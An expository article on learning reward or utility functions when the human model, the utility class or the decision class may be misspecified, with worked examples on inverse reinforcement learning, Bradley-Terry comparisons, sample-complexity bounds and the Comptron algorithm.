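# Learning reward functions when the true utility is unknown and the model may be misspecified

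## What is being learned, and what can be wrong with the model?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from what they do or say, and then acts on the result. It exists because people find it hard to write down what they want. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) gives driving as an example, since it would be hard to write a formula for how a driver trades off speed, comfort and safety. Asking people to put numbers on their preferences hardly helps. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) points out how hard it would be to say how bad it is to mistake a stop sign for a red signal, compared with mistaking it for a post-box.

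So the learner has to infer what people want from indirect evidence, which requires assumptions. Some of those assumptions will be false, and what the learner can still achieve and guarantee is then partly a question about people and partly a mathematical one.

### Utility, decisions and excess risk

A utility function u gives each situation x and decision y a number u(x, y), here between 0 and 1, for how good it is to decide y in situation x. Bhatia and colleagues put no further condition on u, so it can be arbitrarily irregular. The learner never sees u. It must pick one rule from a decision class F, a fixed collection of decision rules that each turn every situation into a decision. F might contain every straight-line boundary between two groups of data points, or every setting of the weights in one neural network. Situations arrive at random from a distribution that the learner does not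 know but can sample.

The score of a rule f is its expected utility,

U(f) = E[u(x, f(x))],

where E stands for the average over random situations. If the learner picks the rule f̂, its excess risk is the distance to the best rule that it could have picked:

excess risk(f̂) = max{U(f) : f in F} − U(f̂).

Averaging utility across situations assumes that enough small gains can make up for one disaster. Economists and statisticians commonly make this assumption, and the results that follow from the definition depend on it.

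In a hypothetical example, a patient is waiting for test results, and her phone must either ring for each incoming call or send it to voicemail.

| Caller | Share of calls | Utility if the phone rings | Utility if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Friend | 40% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Clinic | 20% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The phone offers three rules: always ring, never ring, or ring only for saved contacts. Her friends are saved contacts, but the clinic is not. Always ringing has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.64, compared with 0.48 for ringing only for contacts and 0.36 for never ringing. The contacts rule therefore has an excess risk of 0.16. Silencing only sales calls would give 0.68, but none of the three rules can distinguish the clinic from a salesman when neither is a saved contact. Excess risk does not include this further 0.04 because it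 compares the learner only with rules it could have chosen.

In multi-step problems, researchers call the utility function a reward function and the decision rule a policy. They use "regret" for the true reward that the learner gives up by following its own policy instead of the best available one.

### Where the evidence comes from

Economists have the longest experience with this kind of inference. In the theory of revealed preference, a shopper with a budget sees prices and buys a bundle of goods, and the economist supposes that no other affordable bundle had a higher utility. In 1967 Sydney Afriat gave exact conditions under which a finite record of prices and purchases fits at least one well-behaved utility function (concave, continuous and increasing). But a function that fits the record may still fail to predict the next purchase. *Learning from revealed preference* (Beigman and Vohra,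 2006) introduced a statistical model to study prediction, and *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) traces the recent work on learning utilities from purchases to that paper. Beigman and Vohra's main result is that the class of all demand functions (rules from prices to purchases) is too rich to learn from any finite sample, but certain narrower classes are learnable. An economist who wants forecasts with a stated degree of confidence must therefore restrict the class of demand functions, and the restricted class may exclude the true one.

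Computer scientists came to a similar problem through robots and game-playing programs. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) instead looked for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. They used Markov decision processes, in which every action moves the world to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to revealed preference. The difference, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), is that economists' work on preferences typically deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of them.

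Ng and Russell first described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found it to be inconveniently large. It includes a reward of zero in every state, which makes all policies equally good. They called this problem degeneracy; later writers speak of partial identifiability, meaning that several different reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This leads to a linear program that can be solved efficiently, but the reward function it selects may not be the person's own.

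Both traditions, in their original form, suppose that the person chooses perfectly. Real people slip, and the usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, under which better decisions are more likely without being certain:

P(person decides y in situation x) = exp(β·u(x, y)) / Σ exp(β·u(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all the available decisions y′. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best decision takes nearly all the probability. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of the field at the time.

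Instead of watching, the learner can ask. The simplest question shows a person two decisions for one situation and asks which is better. The standard human model for the answers carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(person prefers y₁ to y₂ in situation x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)])).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of u, so utility differences can now exceed 1. If the utilities are equal, the person chooses each option with probability 50%. The probability of choosing the better option rises to 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3. Under this model, the learner infers the size of a preference from how often the person gives the "wrong" answer, because errors become rarer as the difference in utility grows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune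 chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, rests on a similar assumption. Questions can also cover several situations at once. In a k-comparison, the person judges which of two lists of decisions over the same k situations has the higher total utility.

### Three things that can be misspecified

A model is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of possibilities it allows. Bhatia's doctoral thesis, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*, lists three things that the usual algorithms make assumptions about: how people represent their objectives, how they respond to questions given those objectives, and how well the learner's hypothesis space can capture them. A slightly different division is convenient when the learner must produce a decision rule: the class of utility functions, the human model and the decision class.

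First, the assumed class of utility functions may not contain the true one. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a letting website does the same, rating flats by adding up points for low rent, floor area, a balcony and a nearby park. A tenant wants somewhere to sit outdoors, so either a balcony or a park would do, and having both is worth no more to her than having one. No set of weights can express this, because in a weighted sum a balcony adds the same amount whether or not there is a park nearby. Even the best weights will therefore rate some flats wrongly, however many of her choices the website collects.

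The human model can be wrong even when the utility class is fine. Suppose someone who is trying to eat less sugar buys chocolate at the supermarket till every Friday. If the learner's human model equates purchases with preferences, the learner concludes that he wants chocolate and puts more of it in front of him. His utility function may be simple, but the learner is wrong about how it leads to his behaviour. Skalse gives a more formal case in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, in which an algorithm assumes that people discount the future exponentially, at a constant rate, but its data come from someone who discounts hyperbolically. That person gives extra weight to the immediate future, and so abandons on Friday the plans they made on Monday.

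Skalse holds that such errors are unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to a recipe for artificial general intelligence. That may be too strong, because an accurate statistical description of how shoppers behave at the till could fall well short of such a recipe. But his argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody has an exact model of human behaviour now, which is hard to dispute.

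The decision class is wrong when it contains no rule that decides correctly everywhere. For example, even if the patient explained her utilities fully and truthfully, her phone would still either let the salesmen through or silence the clinic.

A false utility class or a false human model corrupts what the learner infers, and more data of the same kind may only make it more confident in a wrong answer. Bhatia and colleagues criticize methods that assume a class of utilities and fit it to people's choices for offering no guarantee about how performance degrades when the true utility lies outside the class. With a poor decision class, by contrast, the learner may have everything right and still be forced to make mistakes, so it needs to know which mistakes are least harmful.

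### Realizable and agnostic learning

Learning theorists had already dealt with false assumptions in a simpler setting, where the learner only has to decide whether something belongs to a category. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) is the starting point. It assumes that some program in a known class can recognise the concept to be learned, such as "table". The learner receives random examples of the concept and can sometimes ask an oracle (perhaps a human expert) whether another case is an example. For a number h that the user sets, the learner must, in a feasible amount of time and with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produce a program from the class that never accepts a non-member and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the true examples. The problem is called realizable because the target belongs to the class.

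The statistical core of the paper is a small lemma, which Valiant illustrates with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds S types of marble in unknown proportions, and the learner wants a sample whose types make up at least 99% of the urn. As long as the missing types make up at least 1%, every draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new one, and there are only S types to find. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, with h = 100 here. For ten types this is about 2,920 draws, whatever the proportions. Halving both the tolerance and the permitted chance of failure raises the figure to about 6,120. The sample size grows roughly in proportion to h, or equivalently to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error.

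The same growth appears for any finite class of N rules of which one is perfect. Consider a rule that errs on more than a share ε of situations. It survives m random tests without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule survives is at most N times as large. If the learner accepts a probability δ of failure, it needs

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

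examples, after which it may pick any rule with a clean record.

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that the class contains a perfect rule. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, in *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (1992), explain that the name refers to the algorithm's designer giving up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. *Agnostic Learning*, the abstract of a later overview of the field, credits the approach to them and to David Haussler, and notes that it can also be viewed as learning with arbitrary or even adversarial noise. Haussler's version, published in full in 1992, borrows from statistical decision theory. The learner takes actions, a fixed loss function measures how bad each action is given the outcome, and the learner aims for an expected loss close to the smallest achievable within the class. If even the best rule in the class is poor, the learner's rule will be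 poor too, and the guarantee will still hold.

Every rule may make some mistakes, so the learner can no longer reject a rule for a single one. Instead, it uses empirical risk minimisation, picking the rule with the lowest average loss on the sample. This is safe if the class has uniform convergence, meaning that on a large enough sample, the average losses of all rules in the class are simultaneously within ε/2 of their true expected losses. The chosen rule's true loss is then at most ε/2 above its sample loss. Its sample loss is no higher than the best rule's sample loss, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true loss. The chosen rule's true loss is therefore within ε of the best rule's.

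How many examples does this take? Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expectation. For losses between 0 and 1 and a single rule, the chance of an error larger than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Multiplying by N and setting the result to at most δ gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

Imagine that the phone's maker has 1,000 candidate rules in place of three and wants to be right with 95% confidence, so that N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The two formulas then ask for these numbers of calls:

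| Tolerated error ε | One rule is perfect | No assumption about the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 2,120 |
| 0.05 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 0.01 | 991 | 211,933 |

The square arises because the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. To halve the difference one can detect between two failure rates, such as 20% and 21%, one therefore needs four times as many samples. In the realizable case some rule never fails, so a single failure is enough to tell another rule apart from it. The two rates are typical but not universal. If the best rule is very nearly perfect, the requirement falls back towards 1/ε. The formulas also give sample sizes that are sufficient, not the smallest possible.

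The size of the class, N, has little effect on the number of examples required because it enters through a logarithm. Increasing N from a thousand rules to a million raises the agnostic requirement at ε = 0.10 from 2,120 examples to 3,501. Bounds for infinite classes replace ln N with another measure of richness, such as the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

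### When the loss itself is unknown

All of this assumes that the learner can compute the loss of any rule on any sampled example. This is easy in ordinary classification, where the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so a list of calls with the right decision for each is enough to score any number of rules. Bhatia and colleagues keep the rest of the classical set-up, including the unknown distribution of situations, but their learner can't compute the loss because it must do well by the true utility u without being given u.

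Suppose the patient marks the right decision for every call in a long log from her phone. The contacts rule gets 20% of the calls wrong, all of them from the clinic, while always ringing gets 40% wrong, all of them sales calls. The log doesn't include the utility gap of a call, which is the utility of the better decision minus that of the worse. This gap is 1.0 for the clinic and 0.1 for a salesman. Empirical risk minimisation on the number of mistakes picks the contacts rule and so incurs the excess risk of 0.16, and a longer log only confirms the choice.

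## Why are correct choices and simple comparisons not enough?

When there are two possible decisions, the expected utility of a rule f splits into two parts:

U(f) = E[utility of the better decision] − E[gap(x) · 1{f is wrong in x}].

Here gap(x) is the utility gap in situation x, and 1{…} equals 1 when the rule is wrong and 0 when it is right. The first part is the same for every rule, so the best rule is the one whose mistakes lose the least utility in total. A log of correct decisions, like the patient's call log, does not record gap(x).

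The gaps don't always matter. If one rule in the decision class is right everywhere, it has no excess risk whatever the gaps are, and the log is enough to find it. Bhatia and colleagues show that in this case, not knowing the utility function adds nothing to their bound on the excess risk. A nearly perfect rule also has little excess risk. Since no gap exceeds 1, a rule that errs in 1% of situations has an excess risk of at most 0.01. The gaps start to matter when every available rule makes a fair number of mistakes.

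### Equally many mistakes

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally common clusters of data points and two rules that each get one cluster wrong. To put numbers on this example, suppose a car passes three kinds of red object equally often and can follow one of two rules.

| Object | Right decision | Utility gap | Brake for red lights only | Brake for anything red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
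| Red traffic light | Brake | 0.6 | Right | Right |
| Post-box | Drive on | 0.1 | Right | Wrong |
| Stop sign | Brake | 0.9 | Wrong | Right |

Each rule gets a third of the objects wrong. Braking for anything red has an expected loss of 0.1/3, or about 0.03, from needless stops, while braking only for lights has an expected loss of 0.9/3 = 0.30 from missed stop signs. A learner that picks the lights-only rule therefore has an excess risk of (0.9 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.27. The log of correct decisions doesn't reveal this difference, because both rules match it equally often.

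Neither a longer log nor a cleverer use of it would help. On another road, the gaps could be reversed, with stop signs at deserted crossings and a car that brakes for a post-box likely to be hit from behind. The correct decisions are the same on both roads, so the learner receives the same log from each and must treat them alike. Whichever rule it picks, it loses 0.27 on one of the roads. Choosing between the rules by tossing a coin lowers the expected loss to 0.13 on each road, and any other odds would do worse on one of them. Bhatia and colleagues write this as an excess risk of Ω(1), meaning that in the worst case it stays above some positive constant however much data the learner receives.

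Asking people to compare two decisions in the same situation leaves the learner where it was. With only two options, "Is it better to brake or to drive on at this stop sign?" is just a request for the correct decision. With more options the answers do add something, since the learner can find out that mistaking a stop sign for a post-box is worse than mistaking it for a red light. But it still can't find out whether to get the stop sign right or the post-box. If all the utilities at stop signs were ten times smaller, every comparison between two decisions at a stop sign would come out the same way. (A 2-comparison, which covers both objects in one question, would break the tie.)

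Bhatia and colleagues' formal lower bound covers only questions about two or more situations at once. For questions about a single situation, they rely on the three-cluster example, but the two-roads argument is enough to prove the point.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for language models. The situation is now a prompt, the decision is a response, and the decision class consists of the models that a developer can reach by fine-tuning. They show that no algorithm can always pick the developer's favourite model from data that record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their data are identical, so the algorithm gives both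 developers the same model, even though they prefer different ones. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, while the other slightly improves two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons even though its improvements are worth far less in total.

Ordinary training makes some answers worse while improving others, even if a large neural network can learn to answer both prompts well. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it started. Some of the 27% may reflect noisy labels, and it is less clear whether a larger or better trained model would have to make some answers worse.

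### Strength of preference from errors

The argument so far supposes that people never err, or that their errors have nothing to do with what is at stake. Under the Bradley-Terry model the errors do depend on the stakes, and this gives the learner a way in. If p(x) is the chance of a correct answer about situation x, and the reliability β is written out instead of being absorbed into the scale of utility, the learner can solve the model's formula for the gap:

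gap(x) = (1/β) · ln[p(x) / (1 − p(x))].

With β = 1, people should choose correctly 52.5% of the time at the post-box and 71.1% of the time at the stop sign. After about 50 answers to each question, the difference between the two rates is about twice its standard error. The learner can then conclude that the stop sign matters more than the post-box, although nobody has compared the two directly.

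Now suppose that people answer the stop-sign question with β = 0.1, perhaps because the photographs are dark. They choose correctly only 52.2% of the time. A learner that still assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 0.09 for the stop sign, slightly less than the 0.1 it infers for the post-box, so it adopts the lights-only rule. More answers don't correct this mistake. With a hundred answers to each question, the learner is almost equally likely to infer either order, and with about 320,000 to each, it can be confident in the wrong one.

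The error rate depends only on the product β · gap(x). A learner can't separate the two factors without information about how β varies between situations, and the usual assumption is that it doesn't vary. An example from Whitfill and Slocum makes this assumption hard to believe. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Because people make both choices equally often, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements equal importance. But how often people choose correctly depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as on how much it matters.

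Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the learner can't measure an error rate. It has to pool answers to different questions, which requires further assumptions about which questions are alike.

One proposed solution is to ask annotators how strong their preferences are. For more than 25,000 pairs, annotators stated how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and they reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. This is decent evidence that the payments contain information that the choices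 lack. But the payments were hypothetical, and the accompanying guarantee assumes that utility is linear in money, so that a dollar is worth the same whatever it buys.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument seems weaker, because the model describes the noise in answers to a given question and doesn't specify how the gaps should be spread over different questions.

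Systematic errors, like random ones, can help a learner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a far-sighted driver who merges and stays in her lane whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver in the same position starts to overtake if he likes speed and stays in his lane if he doesn't, so his behaviour is more informative. They also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behaviour.

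All this requires the learner to have an accurate model of the human. When Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and had the learner treat their errors as random noise, the learner sometimes ended up with worse beliefs about the reward than it had started with. A learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. The people in these experiments are all simulated because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one.

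### Choices under uncertainty

Even a driver who never makes a mistake reveals the ratio of the gaps if she sometimes has to act without knowing what she is looking at. Suppose she sees a red shape in the fog that is a stop sign with probability q and otherwise a post-box. Her expected loss is 0.9q if she drives on and 0.1(1 − q) if she brakes, so she should brake when q is at least 0.1. An observer who watches her on enough foggy mornings will see her switch at around 10% and can infer that missing a stop sign is nine times as bad as braking for a post-box, which he could not learn from clear mornings alone.

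Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, calculate how many such decisions an observer needs. Their setting is inverse decision theory, and their main example is an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Each of the four possible outcomes has its own cost. If the right decision is always better than the wrong one, the four costs reduce to a single number c between 0 and 1, where c is the cost of treating a healthy patient and 1 − c is the cost of missing a heart attack. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack, given the records and test results, is at least c.

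The observer looks for a threshold ĉ that fits all the decisions in the sample. It will be within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is at least

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε),

where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. The reasoning resembles the urn of marbles. The estimate is good enough once the sample contains a case just above the threshold and a case just below it, each within ε. Each of these bands has probability at least p_c · ε, so m decisions all miss a given band with probability at most e^(−m · p_c · ε), and the 2 in the formula is there because there are two bands. If the probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1 and 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, it takes 3,689.

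Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also prove that if the doctor always knows the diagnosis, then for any method there is some value of c for which its estimate is off by at least ε with probability at least one half, however many decisions it is given.

The doctor doesn't have to use all the available information. She might make the best decisions she can from blood pressure and heart rate alone. If the observer knows which information she uses, the same number of decisions is enough under a mild technical condition. If he knows only that she ignores some of it, he may have to work out which, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. This case also requires a smoothness condition, without which c can be impossible to identify. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer knows only that her decisions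 are close to optimal, even unlimited data may not identify c.

The observer also has to know how likely each diagnosis is given what the doctor sees, and the doctor must act on those same probabilities. Suppose the driver in the fog believes the chance of a stop sign is 30% when it is really 10%. If she starts to brake at that point, the observer mistakes her false belief for a preference and infers a cost ratio of nine to one, when her own ratio is seven to three. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not minimise expected loss at all, and mention prospect theory, a rival account from behavioural economics, as a subject for later work.

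Laidlaw and Russell extend their method to estimate a separate c for each group of patients, such as those with and without insurance, to test whether a doctor treats the groups alike. But each threshold only fixes the balance between the two kinds of mistake within one group. A doctor who counted every mistake about an uninsured patient at half weight would use exactly the same thresholds as one who counted them in full. This further limit matters more for a learner with a poor decision class. If its only available rules err on one group or the other, it can't tell from the thresholds which group's errors are worse.

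### Watching someone who is still learning

People do not always know what they want. Someone new to a film service may watch a range of genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers, so her early choices may not reflect her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she likes. In each round, the viewer takes an action and receives a reward. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and tries to predict the reward function.

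Suppose first that the observer assumes only that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that the average reward she gives up per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that her latest action is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, his predictions lose at most 1 more in total than her actions do. A similar result holds with several states if he remembers her last action in each.

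He can't learn how much she likes the other actions, though. Suppose she watches only thrillers from the first evening on. She has no regret whether all genres are equally good or thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so in at least one of them his error about the rewards is as large in the last round as in the first.

The observer can do better if the viewer is Boltzmann-rational with respect to her current reward estimates and those estimates converge to the truth. He can then estimate the rewards by taking the logarithm of how frequently she takes each action and dividing by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound his error for every action, including the bad ones. If her errors total at most about √T over T rounds, his do too, up to a logarithmic factor, so his average error per round goes to zero. For several states, they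 prove a similar bound that gives less weight to states she has rarely visited.

This works because a Boltzmann viewer with a fixed β keeps choosing bad films occasionally. It also means she is not a no-regret learner, since the regret from those choices keeps adding up. The observer has to know β and fix the sum of the rewards in advance, because adding a constant to all of them would not change her behaviour. The bound gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer, so the guarantee is weakest for people who choose most reliably. For two actions with a gap of 0.9 and β = 10, a viewer who knows her own tastes picks the worse one about once in 8,100 rounds, so the bound contains a factor of 8,100.

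An observer can also learn about a no-regret learner's rewards if he knows how she explores. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that follow upper-confidence rules, which favour actions whose reward could still plausibly be high. Such a learner has to try the alternatives before giving up on them, which rules out the viewer who watches only thrillers from the start. Guo and colleagues show that an observer can recover the true rewards, but only as accurately as her exploration allows.

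According to a summary of the result in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026), the average error is at least 1/(16√N) for an action that the learner expects to try N times, with N at least 1. A standard no-regret learner tries a bad action only about log T times in T rounds, so halving the bound requires quadrupling log T, for example by going from a thousand rounds to a trillion.

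Petriconi and colleagues aim to recover only the gaps that the learner currently believes in, which may differ from the true ones. They show how to calculate these believed gaps from the probability of each action, for a family of learners that choose at random according to their estimates and uncertainty. The observer needs good estimates of those probabilities, and the calculation becomes unstable as the learner settles on one action, because many different gaps would then produce almost the same behaviour.

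## How can a learner do well with no assumption about the utility?

Most of the methods so far can recover the stakes only if the learner has an accurate model of how people err, explore or decide under uncertainty. Bhatia and colleagues instead have the learner ask about several situations at once, so that the answers depend on the stakes even when nobody makes a mistake. They show that this learner can come close to the best rule in its class whatever the utility function is.

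### Comparing lists of decisions

A k-comparison covers k situations, x₁ to x_k, and offers two lists of decisions for them, y₁ to y_k and z₁ to z_k. The person answers that the first list is better if

u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(x_k, y_k) ≥ u(x₁, z₁) + … + u(x_k, z_k),

and otherwise that the second is. The same situation can appear several times. If both lists make the same decision somewhere, that decision adds the same amount to both totals and can't affect the answer. A learner that may ask 16-comparisons can therefore ask any shorter question too, by padding it out.

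At k = 1, this is the ordinary comparison of two decisions in one situation. Bhatia and colleagues call the other extreme, a person who can compare lists of any length, the unlimited oracle. Repeating a situation in a list gives it more weight. Suppose the patient would rather miss three calls from friends than one from the clinic, but would rather miss the clinic's call than four from friends. Then her utility gap for a friend's call is between a quarter and a third of her gap for a clinic call. Longer lists narrow the range. If she would rather miss 33 calls from friends than ten from the clinic, but not 34, the ratio is between 0.294 and 0.303.

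Dividing both totals by k turns them into averages, and the average utility of a list is the expected utility of a lottery that picks one of its k entries at random. A k-comparison is therefore a choice between two lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k. The unlimited oracle can compare lotteries with any probabilities.

This connects the questions to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They considered someone who can rank any two lotteries and whose rankings are transitive. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one never reverses her preference, and any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed by others if its chance is small enough. Such a person has a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery she prefers, and it is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. On this view, the numbers u(x,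 y) get their meaning from her answers to the unlimited oracle's questions. A person who can only manage short lists supplies a coarser version of the same information.

### Choosing a rule without learning the utility function

The learner proceeds in two stages. It draws n situations at random and uses the person's answers to estimate the utility û(xᵢ, y) of each decision in each of them. It then picks the rule in the decision class with the highest average estimated utility on this sample:

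f̂ = the f in F that maximises (1/n) · [û(x₁, f(x₁)) + … + û(x_n, f(x_n))].

To choose a rule, the learner only has to estimate how well each rule does on average. It never estimates the utility of a decision outside the sample, even though the rule will go on to make decisions in new situations. The utility function can be so irregular that the utilities of a million calls don't help predict the utility of the next one, but the learner can still estimate a rule's average utility from a sample. Similarly, a pollster can estimate the average income in a country from a few thousand households without being able to predict what the next household earns.

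Theorem 2 in Bhatia and colleagues' paper makes this precise by bounding the excess risk with a sampling error plus an estimation error. To see where the two parts come from, let U_S(f) be the average true utility of a rule on the sample and Û_S(f) its average estimated utility. Let s be the largest difference between U(f) and U_S(f) for any rule in the class, and let a be the largest error in any estimated utility on the sample. If f* is the best rule in the class, then

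U(f*) ≤ U_S(f*) + s
≤ Û_S(f*) + s + a
≤ Û_S(f̂) + s + a
≤ U_S(f̂) + s + 2a
≤ U(f̂) + 2s + 2a.

The first and last lines move between the whole population and the sample, and each adds s to the bound. The second and fourth move between true and estimated utilities, and each adds a. The third line adds nothing, because the learner chose f̂ to have the highest estimated utility. The excess risk is therefore at most 2s + 2a. Only a depends on the utility estimates, and only on those for sampled situations.

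We still need to show that s is small even though nobody knows anything about u. For a single rule, the numbers u(x₁, f(x₁)), …, u(x_n, f(x_n)) are independent draws between 0 and 1, which is all Hoeffding's inequality requires. The sample sizes for agnostic learning therefore apply unchanged, with 2s as the tolerated error, and the phone maker needs no more calls than if it had known the loss from the start. An irregular utility function does not make this harder, because the one true u gives each rule a single average and the learner isn't searching through possible utility functions.

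The decision class must be limited. If it contained every possible rule, the learner could pick one that made the best decision on all the sampled calls and the worst decision on all others, and s would stay large however many calls it sampled. A learner that fits a utility function and then takes the apparently best decision in each new situation has a similar problem, because it relies on its estimates being right where it has no evidence. To justify those estimates, it would have to restrict the class of utility functions. Bhatia and colleagues restrict the class of rules instead, which has the advantage that the designer chooses the rules and so knows what is in the class.

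### Comptron

The learner still has to get its estimates from the person. When there are two possible decisions in each situation, it only needs to know which is better and by how much. Bhatia and colleagues' Comptron algorithm is designed to find this out.

Comptron first uses a 1-comparison to find the better decision in each sampled situation. It then finds the situation with the largest gap. A 2-comparison shows which of two situations would be worse to get wrong, so the learner can keep that one and compare it with the next until it has gone through them all. Because comparisons don't reveal the unit of utility, Comptron sets the largest gap to 1. It then finds every other gap as a fraction of the largest by binary search, which narrows a range by repeatedly testing its midpoint.

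Suppose k = 16 and the learner is estimating the patient's gap for a call from a friend. The true gap is 0.3, and the clinic has the largest gap, 1. The learner starts with only the bounds 0 and 1 for the friend's gap, and its first estimate is 1. It has the patient imagine eight calls from the friend and four from the clinic, and choose whether the phone should ring only for the friend or only for the clinic. Ringing for the friend is worth 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to her and ringing for the clinic is worth 4, so she chooses the clinic. The learner lowers its upper bound on the friend's gap to 4/8, then repeats the question with two clinic calls and then three.

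| Eight calls from the friend, against | Totals | She chooses | Possible range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any question) | | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Four from the clinic | 2.4 and 4 | Clinic | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two from the clinic | 2.4 and 2 | Friend | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three from the clinic | 2.4 and 3 | Clinic | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.375 |

The estimate is always the top of the remaining range. After three questions the range is 1/8 wide, so the estimate can be too high by at most 2/k = 0.125, and here it is too high by 0.075. A more precise estimate would require more than eight copies of the friend's call, and so a larger k.

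If the sampled calls occur in the same proportions as before (40% sales, 40% friends and 20% clinic), different values of k give the following estimates.

| k | Gap, sales | Gap, friends | Loss if it always rings | Loss if it rings only for contacts | Loss if it never rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
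| 16 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| True values | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

At k = 2 the search involves no questions, so the learner again just counts mistakes and picks the contacts rule, which has an excess risk of 0.16. At k = 4 it can't decide between the two leading rules, and from k = 8 it picks the best one. Always ringing makes twice as many mistakes as the contacts rule, so the learner has to know whether a clinic call matters at least twice as much as a sales call, whereas with the car's two rules it was enough to know which mistake was worse.

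For n situations, Comptron asks n questions to find the better decisions, n − 1 to find the largest gap, and log₂(k/2) for each remaining situation. The total is O(n log k), where O means "at most a constant multiple of". For 1,000 calls, that comes to 4,996 questions at k = 16. Raising k to 1,024 roughly doubles the number of questions, to 10,990, while the largest possible error in a gap falls from 0.125 to about 0.002. Greater accuracy therefore takes relatively few extra questions, but the person has to think about hundreds of calls at once.

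Sampling more situations reduces s, but the estimation error due to k remains until the learner can ask longer questions. Bhatia and colleagues show that the resulting excess risk falls as O(1/k), and that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case.

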